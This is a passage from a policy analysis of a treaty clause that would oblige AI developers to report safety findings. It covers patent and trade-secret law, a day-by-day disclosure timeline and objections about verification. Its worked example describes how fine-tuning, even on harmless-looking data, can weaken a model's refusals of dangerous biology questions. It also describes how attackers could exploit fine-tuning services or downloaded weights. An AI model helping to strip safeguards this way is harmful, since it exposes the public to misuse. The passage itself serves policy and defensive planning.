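| Licences for patents | Article 31 requires case-by-case decisions, payment and review | Payment required |
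| Licences for trade secrets | Article 31 doesn't apply, and the limits of Article 39 are untested | Probably a taking, so payment required |
| Delayed publication | No conflict | No conflict |
| Remedies | Consistent with the duty to give owners access to the courts | Compensation is what the Constitution requires for a taking |

If the owner of a patented mitigation objected, a free licence would conflict with Article 31 of TRIPS, which requires payment to the owner. Governments also couldn't license every future mitigation in advance, because they must decide case by case. TRIPS has an exception for essential security interests, but it covers listed situations such as war or another emergency in international relations, and a flaw in a model's refusals would rarely qualify.

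Governments could avoid the problem by getting the owner's consent in advance. The World Health Organization's influenza contracts require manufacturers to promise benefits before they receive a virus. A government could similarly give computing power, research money or public contracts only to developers that agree to license their mitigations. Because the licence would be voluntary, Article 31 wouldn't apply. A developer that wanted none of these could still refuse, and the government would then have to pay for a compulsory licence.

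The reporting duty is also easier to defend under American law if developers get something in return, as the company did in *Monsanto*. The clause would give them access to other developers' findings, but a court might not accept that as a benefit, especially for a developer so far ahead that it learns little from the others.

TRIPS also requires each WTO member to protect the intellectual property of other members' nationals at least as well as that of its own. A country in the treaty therefore couldn't offer its own developers a protected channel while publishing the secrets of a developer from a WTO member that hadn't joined the treaty.

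### How one finding would travel

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Suppose many companies use the same fine-tuning step to make their models answer more briefly, and one developer discovers that this step also makes models refuse fewer dangerous questions about biology. In the developer's tests, the refusal rate for these questions falls from 97% to 70% (the numbers are invented). This kind of side effect is realistic, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

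The developer also has a training method that brings refusals back to 96%. The general idea is to mix examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. The valuable part is the recipe, meaning which examples to use, how many and in what order. The recipe took months to develop and makes the model better at following ordinary instructions.

Current laws might not require the developer to tell anyone. Under the clause, the finding would be passed on as follows, with time counted from the day the developer's staff have reasonable grounds to believe there is a risk.

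| When | Who learns | What they learn | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | The developer's home institute | The warning: the step, the models tested, how serious the problem is and how to reduce it | Not commercially confidential |
| Day 4 | Institutes in all member countries and, through them, developers that use the step | The same warning | They keep the name of the step out of public statements |
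| Day 7 | The public | Advice to retest refusals after any fine-tuning and to restrict biology questions until then | Open |
| Day 15 | All members' institutes | Refusal rates before and after the step, for each model tested | Not commercially confidential, but not yet public |
| Day 30 | Named staff at qualifying institutes | The test questions, a sample of transcripts and the training recipe | For safety use only, on computers that log access |
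| Day 60 | Developers whose models have the flaw | An offer of the recipe | A paid licence, with a secrecy agreement |
| Day 90 | The public | The name of the step and the refusal rates | Unless the institute renews the delay |
| Two years after the claim | Anyone | The recipe | Unless the developer renews the claim or the recipe would help attackers |

The warning on day 4 provides most of the benefit, because a developer that receives it can drop the fine-tuning step or add a filter for biology questions that same day, without learning the recipe. The warning also goes to developers in countries outside the treaty, because their models can hurt people in member countries.

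The licence is harder to arrange. A developer could keep some mitigations secret by running them on its own computers. To do that in this case, it would have to retrain a competitor's model, and the competitor would almost certainly refuse to hand over the weights. An institute could instead apply the method to the competitor's model in a secure facility, so that neither company saw the other's secrets. This would take more computing power and skilled staff than most institutes have, and both companies would have to trust the institute.

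If the developer is American and the affected competitor is Chinese, export controls might prevent the developer from sharing the recipe at all. The Chinese company would still get the warning, the refusal rates and the knowledge that a fix exists. That would help it a good deal, because engineers search more confidently for a solution they know someone has found. But its customers would keep using a weaker model until it found a fix.

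The decision on day 90 depends on who could misuse the name of the step. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. An attacker could use such a service to weaken the model's refusals with data that looks harmless, so the institute should wait to publish the name until these companies have fixed the problem. People who have downloaded a model's weights can already remove its safeguards deliberately. The Government.nl text of the Paris Declaration mentions this danger. Those attackers would learn little from the name, but ordinary users of downloaded models need it to know which step to avoid. The institute probably couldn't publish the name for downloadable models and withhold it for the others, because the step is the same for both.

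### Five objections

Rival governments could join the treaty to collect secrets, but the clause limits what they would get. All members would receive warnings and summaries, which help a competitor only a little. Recipes would go only to institutes that have shown they can protect them. If something leaked, access logs would help to identify the leaker, and the owner of the leaked material could claim compensation.

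This should work reasonably well between allies. It seems less likely to work between the United States and China, because someone who has read a short training recipe can repeat it from memory without leaving a trace. The owner might notice years later that a competitor's model had improved, but couldn't easily prove why. American officials would probably refuse to certify a Chinese institute, and China would probably refuse to certify an American one. The two countries would then exchange warnings and test results but few training methods.

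A reporting duty could also discourage developers from looking for problems. A company that doesn't test its model in biology has nothing to report, and no record that victims could use in court. Governments can respond by requiring tests for the dangers in the annex, so that developers can't avoid reporting by not testing. They can also be lenient with companies that report promptly. In American aviation, people who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Paid licences also give developers a reason to look for mitigations.

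But officials can't easily tell a careful test from a superficial one, and the worst flaws are often ones nobody thought to test for. Protection from fines also wouldn't stop victims from suing. The clause leaves open whether the treaty should ban such lawsuits. With a ban, developers might search more openly, but injured people would lose their compensation.

Developers will claim too much secrecy if nothing deters them. Under these rules, they can't claim it for the items that matter most to the public, and they must justify every other claim when they submit it. The US Environmental Protection Agency denied many secrecy claims about chemicals once it had to review them, which suggests that such rules make a difference.

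If the institute has too few staff to decide hundreds of claims in 30 days, it could end up approving them with a standard sentence, as EPA did. Some developers would also switch from claiming that information is commercially sensitive to claiming that it is dangerous to publish. The institute decides those claims itself, but its officials are more likely to be blamed for publishing something harmful than for withholding something useful, so they may agree too readily.

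No government could be sure that another had shared everything. It could use several checks together:

- Institutes test released models themselves and ask why a developer didn't report a flaw that they found.
- Employees report hidden findings, with the protection from non-disclosure agreements that If Anyone Builds It proposes. Its draft also offers whistleblowers asylum.
- Independent evaluators work inside the company. Rai reports that OpenAI has indicated it would support giving them access like that of employees.
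- Inspectors visit on suspicion. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a country must let them in within 24 hours.

These checks would probably catch a company that hid a major incident, because many people would know about it and computer logs would record it, but they would often miss a mitigation that only a few engineers knew about. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) calls verifying research limits a weak point in his team's treaty proposal, which relies much more on monitoring chips. Chips are easier to monitor because they are expensive physical objects that use a lot of electricity. A finding can be a few sentences in a notebook, and inspectors can't prove that no such notebook exists. Whistleblowers are more likely to come forward in countries with independent courts, so an open society might reveal more than a closed one under the same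 rules.

Countries that stay out of the treaty would receive the warnings without contributing. Members should accept this, since a warning that makes a foreign model safer protects them too. Members can still keep the evidence, test methods and licences for themselves. The national laws in the clause also apply to any developer that sells models in a member country, wherever the developer is based, so it would have to give up those markets to avoid reporting.

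A treaty could put more pressure on countries to join and follow its rules. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* would allow sales of AI chips only to countries that join. Under *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, the agency's council could recommend sanctions against members that break the rules. Such measures may make a country less willing to talk. When the United States and nine partners agreed to protect their AI supply chains, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

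Market access is weak leverage over models that people can download for free, and its strength depends on which countries join. The nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration could threaten to exclude a developer from Britain, France and Japan, but not from the American or Chinese market, where the leading developers are based. If the United States did not join, members could still sign contracts directly with American companies, as the World Health Organization does with vaccine makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have shown that they will sign a declaration that their own government has not signed. A contract would bind them more tightly, but American export controls would still apply to anything they sent abroad, and the companies that declined to sign in Paris could also refuse a contract.
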